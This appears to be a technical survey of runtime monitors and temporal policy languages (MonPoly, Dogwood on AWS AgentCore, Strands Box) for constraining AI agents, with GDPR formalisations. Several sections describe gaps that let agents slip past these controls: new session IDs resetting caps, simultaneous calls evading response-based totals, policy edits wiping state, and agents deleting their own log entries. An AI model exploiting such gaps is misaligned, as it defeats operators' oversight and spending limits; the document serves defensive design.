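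The engineers who monitored the Internet Computer dealt with open-ended requirements in two ways. To check that the blockchain keeps growing, they set a limit of 80 seconds between blocks, although the average gap is about one second. To check that machines eventually recover from errors, they added an "end" event to each test log and required recovery before it, which works only for runs that finish.

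Rule 3, the daily cap, needs a sum. With the aggregation operators that Basin and colleagues added to MFOTL, a formula for violations of the rule is:

```
(s <- SUM a  once[0,24 hours) (refund(c,a) and tp(i)))
and s > 5000
```

The first line adds up the amounts *a* of all refunds from the past 24 hours and assigns the total to *s*. The predicate tp(*i*) gives each refund's position in the trace. MFOTL works with sets, which contain no duplicates, so without this predicate two $300 refunds to Ana at different times would count as one. Two identical refunds at the same position would still count as one, so each event should also carry a unique refund number.

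*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a similar formula to limit each bank customer's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. The formula adds up withdrawals separately for each customer. In the paper's sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so the monitor reports her name and the $12,000 total. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in total but stays within the limit because his two withdrawals, on days 20 and 60, are 40 days apart.

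Grouping can cause errors in rules that set a minimum. Suppose a retailer wants every support team to log at least one identity check a day. A team with no checks does not appear in the grouped count, so a search for counts of zero finds nothing. The Internet Computer study solves this by adding a zero for every known group member before summing.

This version of MFOTL cannot express Rule 6, on confidential files, because its "let" construct does not allow the recursive definition that the rule needs.

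### How a monitor works

A monitor usually looks for violations, so it works with the negation of the policy. For rule 2, the negation is:

```
refund(c) and not once[0,900] verify(c)
```

The monitor keeps a table for each part of the formula, listing the values that make that part true. After each event it updates the smallest parts first and uses them to compute the larger ones. On the example trace, the tables contain:

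| Time | refund(c) | once[0,900] verify(c) | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Ana | – |
| 600 | Ana | Ana | – |
| 700 | Ben | Ana | Ben |
| 1,000 | Ana | – | Ana |

The last column lists the violations. The formula leaves *c* free (unquantified), so the monitor reports which customer's refund broke the rule. The monitor only needs to store Ana's name and the time of her check to compute the third column. By 1,000 seconds this entry is more than 900 seconds old, so the monitor deletes it.

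The general case of "*f* since *g*" takes more work. The algorithm in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) keeps one table of the values and positions at which *g* was true, and another of the positions since which *f* has been true without a break. After each event, it adds new entries, deletes those too old for the window, and combines the two tables to find the values that satisfy the whole formula.

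Formulas that refer to the future delay the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues' program therefore keeps one pointer to the newest event and another to the oldest event it has not yet judged. For rule 5, the second pointer is 30 days behind the first.

A policy engine could pass each proposed refund to the monitor before executing it, and block the refund if the monitor reports a violation.

### Why some formulas cannot be monitored

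The table method works only if every table is finite. The formula "not verify(*c*)" is true of every possible customer name that has no check at that position, and there are infinitely many of these. This causes no trouble in rule 2, because the monitor starts from the few customers in refund(*c*) and removes those with a recent check.

MonPoly, the monitor that Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu describe, checks each formula for this problem before it starts monitoring. It accepts a negation with free variables only when it is combined with a formula that limits their possible values, as in "*f* and not *g*" or "not *g* since *f*". The rules come from database theory, where a query such as "list everyone who is not a customer" has the same problem.

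A harmless-looking policy can fail the test. Basin and colleagues give the example of a policy requiring a manager to approve each published report within six days. Suppose we write this as "publish(*r*) implies eventually[0,6] approve(*m*, *r*)", leaving the manager *m* free. If nobody approves a report, every possible value of *m* makes the negation true, so the table of violations is infinite. The fix is to replace "approve(*m*, *r*)" with "there is an *m* such that approve(*m*, *r*)", because the violation concerns the report rather than any particular manager.

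Other methods accept more formulas or avoid the problem. In their 2008 paper, Basin and colleagues also presented a monitor that represents infinite tables with automata, small machines that recognise which values belong to a table. This monitor allows negation anywhere but runs much more slowly. DejaVu, a monitor for formulas about the past, uses compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) lets quantifiers range only over values in the current event, so its language cannot express a rule about all phone numbers missing from a contact list.

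### How much memory a monitor needs

Memory use depends on the time windows and on how many distinct values appear within them. For rule 2, the monitor must store one entry for each customer verified in the past 15 minutes. For rule 3, it must store the refunds of the past 24 hours. For rule 4, it must store every customer whose consent is still in force, no matter how long ago they gave it.

Time windows require a monitor to store more, even without data. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors that store a variable-sized set of time intervals for each operator with a window. For "once" without a window, a monitor only has to store whether the event has ever happened.

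In the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, memory use grew in proportion to the length of the window or the trace, whichever was shorter. It reached 2.2 gigabytes with unlimited windows and a trace of 13,000 events. The traces were synthetic, and the policies came from American privacy laws, which are more complicated than the retailer's rules. Still, an unlimited window can use a lot of memory even when the trace is short.

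### MonPoly in use

MonPoly began as a Java program, and its developers later rewrote it in OCaml. They used it at Nokia to check how the company handled data from users' phones, and at Google to check two years of logs, which held more than 26 billion events and took up 0.4 terabytes. They split the Google logs into slices and ran separate copies of MonPoly on them.

Later work made the tool more reliable and easier to use. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019) presents a monitor with a formal proof of correctness. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, by Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider, extends MonPoly to read JSON, a text format for structured data that many agents use for tool calls. Earlier versions needed a separate program to flatten each record into a fixed list of values, with dummy entries such as −1 for missing fields,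 and changing that program could mean changing the formulas too.

The Internet Computer study measured MonPoly's performance on a large production system of more than 1,200 machines, which together wrote about 1,500 log entries per second. The researchers formalised eight policies, but only four could be checked against the production logs, because the others needed details that the machines recorded only during testing. They checked these four against three hours of those logs, which contained 16.9 million entries, or about 60 gigabytes. After filtering, about 1.55 million events remained.

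| Policy | Time per event | Kept up with live events? |
|---|---|---|
| No serious errors in the log | 3.93 milliseconds | yes |
| At most two unplanned reboots per data centre in 30 minutes | 3.54 milliseconds | yes |
| No machine logs at an abnormal rate | timed out after 4 hours | no |
| No failed connections except from recent group members | timed out after 4 hours | no |

The times for the first two policies include converting the logs. MonPoly took between 1.5 and 1.75 hours to process the three hours of logs and used only 11 megabytes of memory.

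The reboot policy resembles rule 3, since it counts events in a window. The connection policy resembles rule 2. It treats a failed connection as a violation unless the two machines belonged to the same group in the previous 15 minutes. Yet MonPoly fell behind immediately when checking this policy. Group membership is a lasting condition rather than a single event like an identity check, so the monitor had to store a snapshot of all memberships at many positions in the trace. A retailer could have the same problem with a rule about customers who "had gold status at some time in the last 15 minutes". Splitting the work across several monitors helped, but they still could not keep up.

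A few milliseconds per call would hardly matter for one customer-service agent. A company with thousands of agents would have to test its own formulas, because speed depends heavily on how they are written.

Writing the policies was also hard. The researchers dropped several because the necessary events were missing from the logs, and typing errors and overlooked special cases produced false alarms. Engineers changed log messages without considering the monitor, which broke the conversion program. If a message kept its format but changed its meaning, no tool could detect the problem. However, the team found more kinds of real bugs while drafting the policies than while running the final versions.

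### Auditing an incomplete log

MonPoly assumes that any event missing from the log did not happen, but real logs have gaps, and some conditions need human judgement. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) therefore allows each basic statement to be true, false or unknown. Its algorithm, `reduce`, checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns a new policy containing only the parts that are still undecided.

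One example is a hospital policy. The hospital may send a patient's health information to someone only if the patient has consented, or if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. Suppose the hospital sends Ana's medication list to Dr Lee and labels the purpose "surgery". According to the log, Lee is Ana's doctor and Ana gave no consent. No program can determine whether this purpose counts as treatment, so `reduce` removes everything else and returns only that question. An auditor's answer then settles whether the hospital followed the policy.

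Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that the remaining policy gives the same final answer as the original, whatever information arrives later. They ensure that the algorithm finishes by requiring each quantifier to have a condition that only finitely many values can meet, such as "for every message *that the hospital sent*".

They applied the method to the 84 clauses on sending data in the privacy rule of HIPAA, an American law on health information. They estimated that a computer could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the remaining 43, people would have to judge a larger share of the conditions. The method could not handle one clause of GLBA, an American law on financial privacy, because that clause requires a recursive definition, as rule 6 does.

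`Reduce` searches the stored log again each time it runs, which is slow. Chowdhury and colleagues combined it with a monitor's tables. Before monitoring begins, their program determines which parts of the formula it can tabulate in advance. Suppose a rule refers to the accounts a customer owned in the past, and the retailer's database can list the accounts of a given customer but cannot list all customers. The program can't build the table early, because it learns which customer to look up only when the refund arrives. It searches the stored log for such parts and uses tables for the rest.

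On synthetic traces, this method's largest speedups over searching alone were 2.5 to 6.5 times for a policy based on HIPAA, where the program could tabulate seven of eight past conditions, and 1.5 times for a GLBA policy, where it could tabulate four of nine. But the faster program requires complete information about each event, so it lacks the "unknown" value that makes `reduce` useful for auditors.

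Neither method protects against log tampering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems handle time, discusses two other approaches to monitoring with missing observations and notes that nobody has evaluated them on manipulated logs. An agent that can delete its own log entries could hide violations from any of these monitors.

### Predicting a violation

MonPoly reports a violation once any fixed waiting period has passed and the events so far prove it. An anticipatory monitor also checks every possible continuation of the trace, so it can report that a goal has become unreachable.

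*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest concert ticket. The agent sees one offer at a time and bookmarks the cheapest so far. Suppose its owner wants to know whether it will end up with ticket 123, which costs €100. Once the agent bookmarks a ticket for €95, it cannot end up with ticket 123, because it never goes back to a more expensive one. An ordinary monitor might not report this until the agent finishes.

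The monitor gives one of four answers: satisfied for now, satisfied permanently, violated for now or violated permanently. It translates the order of events into an automaton and uses an SMT solver for the data. For each state of the automaton, it works backwards to find which data values still allow the rule to end up satisfied or violated.

No algorithm can do this for every formula, even if the only data are numbers with simple arithmetic. Gianola and colleagues therefore exclude quantifiers and identify groups of formulas for which the method always finishes. One group allows comparisons such as "cheaper than" and lookups in a database whose tables do not refer to each other in a circle. It covers the ticket example, but not running totals like the one in rule 3. The database must stay fixed, so ticket prices cannot change. The researchers have built a prototype but so far have tested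 it only in preliminary experiments.

The difficulty comes from reasoning about all possible futures. Comparing two formulas over all traces is a closely related problem, and it is also undecidable for first-order temporal logic.

### Changing a policy while the monitor runs

A retailer may want to change a rule without stopping its agents. If it kept the old log, it could run the log through a new monitor, but a long log takes time to process. It could instead convert the old monitor's tables into tables for the new rule. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* examines when this is possible for monitors that, like MonPoly, keep separate information for each part of a formula.

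Shortening a deadline from 30 days to 15 always works, because the old monitor has recorded how long each open case has been waiting. The retailer could also shorten the window in rule 2 from 15 minutes to 10. Extending it to 30 minutes could fail, because the monitor may already have deleted a check from 20 minutes ago. The retailer would then have to replay part of the log or accept some wrong refusals until the monitor held 30 minutes of history.

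Other changes fail because checking the old rule did not require tracking the events that the new rule depends on. Suppose the old rule requires a notification within 30 days of each use of data, and the new one requires a notification within 30 days of the previous notification. If nobody has used any data, the old monitor is in the same state whether or not a notification has been sent, so its state lacks the information needed to check the new rule.

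The way a formula is written can also affect what a monitor records. "Once a phone check or once an email check" and "once (a phone check or an email check)" mean the same thing. A monitor for the first records the two kinds of check separately, so the retailer can later switch to accepting only email checks. A monitor for the second may record only that one of them happened.

For past-time formulas with time windows but no data, an algorithm can always determine whether a change is possible. Its worst-case memory use grows exponentially with the size of the formulas if time advances in whole units, and is far higher if timestamps can be any real number. For formulas with data, the available method for MonPoly handles some changes correctly but cannot recognise every change that would work.

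## Dogwood: Cedar with conditions on past actions

Dogwood is a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's earlier tool calls. Marc Brooker, Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan of AWS announced it in the summer of 2026. AWS released it as open source and supports it on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains why agents need policies with conditions on past actions. In a traditional application, ordinary code makes actions happen in the right order, so access control can usually check each action separately. An agent chooses its tools, their arguments and their order while it runs, and a call that looks safe on its own may be harmful after another call.

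Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood combines permits and forbids the same way Cedar does. The retailer could therefore keep its $500 limit on single refunds unchanged and add the identity check and the daily cap.

### From the event history to a Cedar decision

Cedar's ordinary conditions go in a `when` block, and Dogwood's conditions on the past go in a `when temporal` block. Here is rule 2, which requires an identity check of the same customer in the 15 minutes before a refund:

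```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m Action::"identity_check"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.customer: context.input.customer,
    output.passed: true
  }
};
```

The operator `formerly within 15m` corresponds to MFOTL's "once" with a window of 0 to 15 minutes. The lines in braces describe the past event to look for. The first line limits the search to events at the same gateway, and AWS requires it in every temporal condition. The second compares `input.customer`, the customer in the past check, with `context.input.customer`, the customer in the current refund. Without this second line, Ana's check would also cover Ben's refund. AWS's *Temporal policies* has a similar example, in which an agent may sell shares only if an approval in the previous hour named the same stock and number of shares.

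Cedar still makes the final decision. As InfoQ describes, Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field of Cedar's request context, and an interpreter fills in this field from the event history before Cedar runs. When the agent proposes Ana's refund at 10:05, the interpreter looks for a passed check of Ana since 9:50. It finds the one from 10:00 and sets the field to true. Cedar then evaluates a stateless policy of roughly this form, where `recent_check` stands for the generated field:

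```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.recent_check };
```

For Ben's refund at 10:09, the interpreter finds no check of Ben, so the field is false, the permit does not apply, and Cedar denies the refund.

This resembles the workaround for plain Cedar, in which the retailer's own host code computed `minutesSinceCheck`. The difference is that Dogwood's interpreter works out the field from the text of the policy, so a reviewer can read there what the field means. Take the stricter version of rule 2, which requires that the customer's *latest* check was in the previous 15 minutes and that the customer passed it:

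```
when temporal {
  !Action::"identity_check"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.customer: context.input.customer,
    output.passed: false
  }
  since within 15m
  Action::"identity_check"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.customer: context.input.customer,
    output.passed: true
  }
};
```

This version refuses a refund to a customer who has failed a check since passing one. The change from the first version appears in the policy text, whereas in plain Cedar it could be entirely in the host code.

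According to InfoQ, Dogwood's standard library defines its operators as macros over a core subset of MFOTL. Besides `formerly`, there are `count_within`, which counts the events in a window, `count_distinct_within`, which counts the different values, and `sum_within`, which computes a running total. Another operator, `bind`, names a total so that a policy can compare it with the current request. All of these operators concern the past. An operator about the future, such as MFOTL's "eventually", would often require the engine to wait for later events, but the engine must decide on a tool call immediately.

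### Requests, responses and errors

One tool call can leave more than one event in the history. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the guide for AgentCore users, lists three kinds:

| Event | When the engine records it | Data it contains |
|---|---|---|
| request | for each authorized request | the tool's inputs |
| response | when the tool returns successfully | the tool's inputs and outputs |
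| error | when the engine denies the request, or the tool returns an error | the tool's inputs |

Each event also identifies the principal, the gateway, the request and the session.

Rule 2 has to match a response, because only a response contains the result of the check. If it matched a request, the agent could satisfy the rule by requesting a check, even if the customer then failed it. The stricter version also depends on how the tool reports a failed check. If the tool returns an error instead of a normal result with `passed` set to false, the engine records an error event, and the condition above does not match it.

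The identity check needs its own permit. Without one, the engine denies every check and records it as an error, so there is never a response to satisfy the condition on refunds. The agent also has to wait for the result before it proposes the refund, because the engine records a response shortly after the call finishes. If the agent sends both calls together, the engine may deny a legitimate refund.

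Checking inputs against earlier outputs also guards against invented data. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the previous hour. If the model makes up an account number, no lookup response will contain it, so the engine denies the transfer.

Error events are less precise, since they cover both denied calls and tool failures. AWS gives an example policy that blocks transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup, on the idea that a denial is a warning sign. By AWS's definition of the event, that policy would also block transfers if the engine allowed the lookup but the tool failed to complete it.

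### The daily cap

Rule 3 limits refunds to $5,000 in any 24 hours. In the notation of AWS's guide, it becomes a forbid:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (dayTotal: Long).
    (sum paid for (paid: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (Action::"issue_refund"::request{
           eventResource: resource,
           input.amount: paid
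         } && tp(pos))))
    == dayTotal && dayTotal > 5000
};
```

The innermost part finds every refund request in the past 24 hours and stores its amount in `paid` and its position in the history in `pos`. The `sum` adds up the amounts to give `dayTotal`, and the forbid applies if `dayTotal` exceeds 5,000. AWS's example uses `>=`, which denies the transfer that reaches the limit. The retailer's rule allows exactly $5,000, so it needs `>`.

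The policy never compares `pos` with anything, but without it equal amounts would count only once, which is also why the MFOTL formula for this rule needed positions. Eleven refunds of $500 would then add up to $500 and would not trigger the cap. An agent could exceed the cap without trying to, because many ordinary refunds are for the same amount.

Counting works the same way. AWS's rate limit counts positions, so it counts events. AWS warns that such a count cannot show that approvals came from different people, because two approvals by one manager count as two. A rule that requires two separate managers must count distinct names, which is what `count_distinct_within` is for in the open-source language.

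### Calls that arrive together

The sum above adds up requests, although only completed refunds cost the retailer money. Replacing `request` with `response` would let simultaneous requests exceed the cap. AWS's announcement gives an example, which InfoQ recounts, of an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a cap of $5,000. None of them has finished when the engine checks the others, so a sum over responses would allow all three.

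| Transfer | Total of requests | Decision | Total of responses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| Second | $4,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| Third | $6,000 | deny | $0 | allow |

If the policy adds up responses, all three transfers go through, and $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requests, the engine denies the third.

The two columns also differ because, as AWS explains, the engine includes the current request's own event when a condition refers to the action under review. A total of requests therefore includes the transfer the agent is requesting, but a total of responses cannot, because that transfer has no response yet. The response version would fail even if the agent sent the transfers one by one. After two completed transfers the total would be $4,000, which is below the cap, so the engine would allow a third. Adding the current amount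 to the total would fix this case but not the simultaneous one, where the engine would compare each transfer with the cap as if it were the only one.

Adding up requests can cause the engine to refuse legitimate refunds. If the payment provider is down and $4,000 of approved refunds fail, their request events still count towards the cap for the next 24 hours, and the agent can issue only $1,000 more. Refunds that the engine denied should not count towards the cap, because the engine records them as errors. When the cap is meant to limit losses, refusing some legitimate refunds is usually better than allowing too many.

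### Rules that match their own request

Including the current request makes the cap work, but it breaks another common rule. A cool-down forbids an action for some time after the last one, for example a second transfer within a minute. The obvious way to write it is to forbid a transfer if there was a transfer request in the past minute:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
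when temporal {
  formerly within 1m
    Action::"transfer_funds"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

This policy blocks every transfer, including the first. When the agent requests a transfer, the history already contains that request, zero seconds old, so the condition is true. Waiting doesn't help, because each new request also meets the condition.

AWS solves this by matching responses instead. The current transfer has no response yet, so it cannot match itself, and the engine blocks only transfers that come within a minute of a completed one. But this brings back the problem with simultaneous calls. If the agent sends two transfers together, neither has a response when the engine checks the other, so both pass. AWS's rate-limit pattern avoids both problems if the limit is set to one request per minute, counting the current one. The minute then starts when the agent requests the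 transfer rather than when the transfer finishes.

AWS's pattern for single-use approvals has the same gap. It permits a transfer if someone gave approval in the past hour and no transfer has finished *since* then, so a finished transfer uses up the approval. But two transfers sent together after one approval both meet this condition, because neither has finished. Adding the limit of one request per minute would stop the second, as long as transfers take less than a minute.

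### Sessions and other limits on AgentCore

All of these conditions search a history, which on AgentCore covers only one session. The caller (the program that sends the agent's calls to the gateway) chooses a session ID and includes it with each request. If the policy engine contains any temporal policy, a request without an ID fails. But the caller can get around some of the rules by using a new ID, because a new session starts with an empty history.

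For rule 2, an empty history is safe because the customer just has to pass another identity check. For rule 3, it resets the total to zero, which can happen without any dishonesty. If each customer conversation has its own session and the agent issues one $500 refund in each of 100 conversations in a day, it refunds $50,000, but no session's total exceeds $500. For the same reason, AWS warns that its rate limits are "not a security control against a determined caller."

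A retailer could use one ID for all its traffic if its own trusted code sets the ID and the session stays open long enough, but a policy edit would still erase the total. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the engine's active temporal policy sessions, and the next request in each one fails until the caller starts a new session. Discarding the old monitor's records avoids having to convert them for a new rule. But if the agent has refunded $4,900 by noon and someone then edits an unrelated temporal policy, the agent can refund another $5,000 that afternoon.

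AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* also introduces separate rate limits for each user, which the gateway applies to requests, tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and connection time. These limits do not track money, so they do not replace rule 3. To enforce the cap across all its conversations, the retailer still needs to keep a total outside the session. Its payment system, for instance, could keep the total and either refuse refunds itself or supply the figure to a Cedar policy.

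The service had three further limits in August 2026:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |

Rule 2 needs one operator, and Rule 3 needs two if `sum` and `formerly` each count as one, as AWS's list of operators suggests. Longer sequences can be split across policies. For example, to require a balance lookup, then a look at past transactions, then a transfer, AWS writes one policy for each step. Each policy checks only that the previous step has finished.

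The 24-hour window is harder to work around. Rule 3 just fits within it, but a monthly limit on withdrawals does not. Short windows do limit how much history the service has to search, and InfoQ notes that evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log.

The history can also have gaps when a request passes through several systems. AgentCore uses an access token, sent with each request, to link an agent's actions. Its components pass this token on automatically, but if a company puts its own gateway between them, that gateway must forward the token, or the temporal policies don't apply. The service also can't track a session from one AWS account or region to another.

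### Consent, erasure and confidential files

Rule 4 allows marketing only if the customer has consented and has not withdrawn. Dogwood can express this condition with `since within`, as "no withdrawal since the last consent". On AgentCore, however, the consent would have to be recorded in the same session and within the past 24 hours. If Ana consented in January, a session in July has no record of it. She may also have consented on a web form, which the agent's gateway never handles.

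A practical substitute is to make the agent look up the consent first:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_marketing", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m Action::"get_consent"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.customer: context.input.customer,
    output.marketing: true
  }
};
```

The engine then relies on the retailer's database to determine whether consent is in force, and the policy ensures that the agent checked recently and for the right customer. If Ana withdraws consent a minute after the lookup, the agent can still send her marketing for up to four more minutes. The open-source language also lets developers declare new kinds of events, such as a consent given on a website, or write small functions that look up a fact for a policy to use.

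The 30-day window in rule 5, on erasure, is too long for AgentCore. Dogwood, like Cedar, can also only allow or deny proposed calls. AWS plans to add liveness properties to the language, but some program would still have to act on the deadline by erasing the data or alerting someone who can. AWS also plans to add windows tied to the clock, such as a calendar day instead of the last 24 hours, and policies for groups of agents that hand work to each other or lock shared resources.

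For rule 6, on confidential files, Dogwood can forbid outgoing email after the agent has read such a file, whatever the email contains. None of its documented operators can follow content through an unlimited number of copies, which Datalog does well.

### Running Dogwood outside AgentCore

AWS intends the open-source interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for making decisions in production. Anyone who builds a production system around Dogwood has to supply a reliable event log. InfoQ lists the requirements in the project's repository: trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for tools and fields, durable storage, a record of decisions, and strict separation between customer organisations' histories. Because tool calls often contain personal data, the operator also needs a policy on how long to keep them.

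In October 2026 AWS released Strands Box, a sandbox that uses Dogwood to control agents on a developer's own machine. A gateway for tool calls is not enough there, because a coding agent can read files and open network connections by running commands and programs. Strands Box confines the agent with Seatbelt, a macOS security feature, and leaves it four ways to reach outside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security, these are a shell command interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for external tools and a gateway for network traffic. Each one needs permission from a local Dogwood engine before it acts.

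All four also write to the same event history, so one rule can connect different kinds of action. Brooker's examples include letting an agent publish code with `git push` only after the tests have passed, and limiting a payments service to $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying to find out what went wrong.

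The network gateway also protects passwords and keys. The agent holds only a placeholder for each key the developer has configured, and the gateway substitutes the real key as the request leaves. If the agent prints all its settings, or someone tricks it into sending them elsewhere, it reveals only placeholders for those keys.

The shared history omits reads of any file that a developer has listed for the agent to use directly, because the operating system controls access to those files without going through Dogwood. If the list includes the customer-data directory, a rule that blocks web requests after the agent has read customer data will never apply. For such a rule to cover a file, the developer has to leave the file off the list, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

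Brooker acknowledges that this design requires users to trust more code than simpler sandboxes do, including two complex interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. The developers wrote it in Rust and tested it heavily to reduce this risk. Strands Box was released as a developer preview that ran only on Macs with Apple's own chips, with Linux support planned.

### What Cedar's analysis tools no longer cover

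AWS chose Cedar for AgentCore partly because Cedar supports automated policy analysis. A policy with temporal conditions loses that analysis, so AWS kept Dogwood as a separate language.

Translating a condition on past actions into a context field hides information needed to compare policies. Suppose the retailer makes rule 2 stricter by shortening its window from 15 minutes to 10. After translation, the old and new policies each depend on a true-or-false field, and nothing in the Cedar text shows that the new field can be true only when the old one is. An analyser that treated the two fields as unrelated would report that each policy permits something the other denies. To get the right answer, it would have to reason about the past actions that determine the fields, and no algorithm can always do that for first-order temporal logic.

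Some guarantees of plain Cedar policies hold whatever temporal policies the retailer adds. For example, a forbid overrides every permit, so a plain policy that forbids refunds above $500 will still block them, provided that every request includes an amount. The retailer can therefore analyse that policy separately. But it cannot show from the plain policies alone that the agent can always issue an $80 refund to a customer who has just passed a check, because a temporal forbid might block it.

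Dogwood's users can test a temporal policy on live traffic in `LOG_ONLY` mode, where AgentCore records the policy's decisions without enforcing them. Like replaying old logs, this finds only the mistakes that actual traffic reveals.

AWS Greenlight, released in preview in December 2026, may recover part of what Dogwood gives up. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, it translates rules into mathematical form and searches for a combination of tool calls that breaks one. If it finds one, it shows the team the sequence as a counterexample. If there is none, the result is a proof that covers only the rules and system the company has described to it. Greenlight sends approved policies to AgentCore or Strands Box, both of which run Dogwood. It is unclear from Help Net Security's report whether the analysis covers Dogwood's time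 windows and running totals, so it is too early to assume that a team could use Greenlight to compare two versions of rule 2 or rule 3.

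## The GDPR written as temporal formulas

Rules 4 and 5, on consent and erasure, simplify parts of the GDPR. Several research groups have tried to translate the law itself, article by article. They also built programs that can carry out an overdue erasure, which neither Cedar nor Dogwood can do.

### From American privacy law to DAPRECO

The first large translations were of American law. In 2010, DeYoung and colleagues wrote formulas for the parts of HIPAA (health privacy) and GLBA (financial privacy) that govern how a system operates. They used a logic with least fixed points, which allow recursive definitions.

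In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) call the DAPRECO knowledge base the most comprehensive formal version of the GDPR. Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues built it from more than 900 formulas and say it covers most of the law except Articles 51 to 76, which deal mainly with regulators. Each formula is an if-then rule. Some state obligations or permissions, but most define when a legal concept applies. Each action gets its own identifier, such as "consent 17" for Ana's act of consenting, so that other parts of the formula can refer to it. Legal experts checked a small portion of the formulas.

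Neither project set out to control a running system. DAPRECO follows the text of the law, including provisions about matters that no log records.

### Consent and its withdrawal

Arfelt and colleagues went through the GDPR's 99 articles looking for requirements that a program could check against a log of actions. They excluded many articles because these concern governments, regulators or a company's internal organisation, such as the duty to appoint a data protection officer. They wrote formulas for parts of eight articles.

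The basic formula requires that consent for the same purpose came before every use of data. For a single company, with customer *c*, data item *d* and purpose *p*, it is:

```
for all c, d, p:
  use(c, d, p) implies once consent(c, p)
```

If Ana agreed to delivery updates and the agent uses her address for marketing, the purposes differ and the formula is false. But it would still allow marketing after she withdrew her consent. Adding withdrawal gives:

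```
for all c, d, p:
  use(c, d, p) implies
    (not withdraw(c, p) since consent(c, p))
```

With *p* set to marketing, this is rule 4.

In the 2019 formulas, consent applied to a class of data, such as telephone numbers, not to a purpose. *Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) added purposes and corrected two mistakes. One was that the old formulas did not check whom the data came from, so any user's consent could justify its use.

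The other mistake concerned the right to object. The GDPR lets companies use some data without consent if they have another legal ground, and customers can object to some of these uses. The 2019 formula allowed a use if there had been no objection *since* the company claimed its legal ground. Suppose the retailer claims a ground on 1 March, Ana objects on 5 March, and the retailer claims the same ground again on 6 March. There has been no objection since the latest claim, so the formula allows the use. The corrected version forbids it, because Ana objected after an earlier claim. "Since" works for consent, which only Ana can renew, but it fails for objections because a company can renew its own claims whenever it likes.

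### Terms that the logic cannot decide

Other legal grounds are also where the main objection to these formulas arises. A company may process data if this is "necessary" for a contract, for example, or if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the customer's. Arfelt and colleagues cover all such grounds with one predicate:

```
for all c, d, p:
  use(c, d, p) implies
    (once legal_ground(c, d)) or
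    (not withdraw(c, p) since consent(c, p))
```

The predicate `legal_ground` is true if the log contains a claim that a ground exists. A retailer that logged such a claim for all its data would never violate the formula, however weak the claims were. The formula can't check whether a use was really necessary, so someone has to judge that separately.

Arfelt and colleagues accept that their monitor cannot determine whether a claim of legal grounds would hold up in court, but it can detect a use of data for which nobody made any claim. They propose that people judge the content of claims and messages, while software checks that each required step happened. For instance, an auditor could read the standard reply to customers who ask for their data, and the monitor could check that every such customer got a reply within 30 days. Hublet and colleagues' 2023 system likewise only records claims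 of legal grounds, so that customers can see them and object.

This answer works well when one judgement covers many events. A lawyer can decide once that a purchase justifies using the customer's postal address for delivery, and the monitor can apply that decision to every order. The answer is less convincing when each case needs its own judgement. The GDPR lists exceptions to the right to erasure, but the 2019 formulas omit them, so every request counts as valid. The monitor would therefore report a violation if a retailer lawfully kept an invoice for the tax authorities after an erasure request.

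Some requirements are hard to express even with this division of work. The GDPR allows companies to collect only the data they need. Arfelt and colleagues tried writing this as "if the company collects data, it eventually uses it". This is a liveness property, so no log can prove a violation. The formula is also too strict, because an airline may ask for an emergency contact and delete it unused if nothing goes wrong.

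### Seventeen violations in one log

Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants to lawyers and architects. The log held 12,151 events about 587 applications from December 2013 to June 2015, before the GDPR applied.

The log didn't record consent or legal grounds, so the researchers had to work out what each type of entry meant. They treated an "application received" entry as consent, because applicants had to tick a consent box before submitting the form. They treated a "review" entry as a use of the application data. They treated an "approve" entry as a legal ground for using the applicant's bank account number, since the foundation needed the number only if it was going to pay.

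MonPoly then processed the log almost instantly and found 17 violations:

| Requirement | Violations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or another legal ground for each use | 8 | Seven applicants gave account numbers before approval; one payment had no recorded approval |
| Erasure within 30 days of a request | 8 | Applicants withdrew their applications, but the foundation never deleted them |
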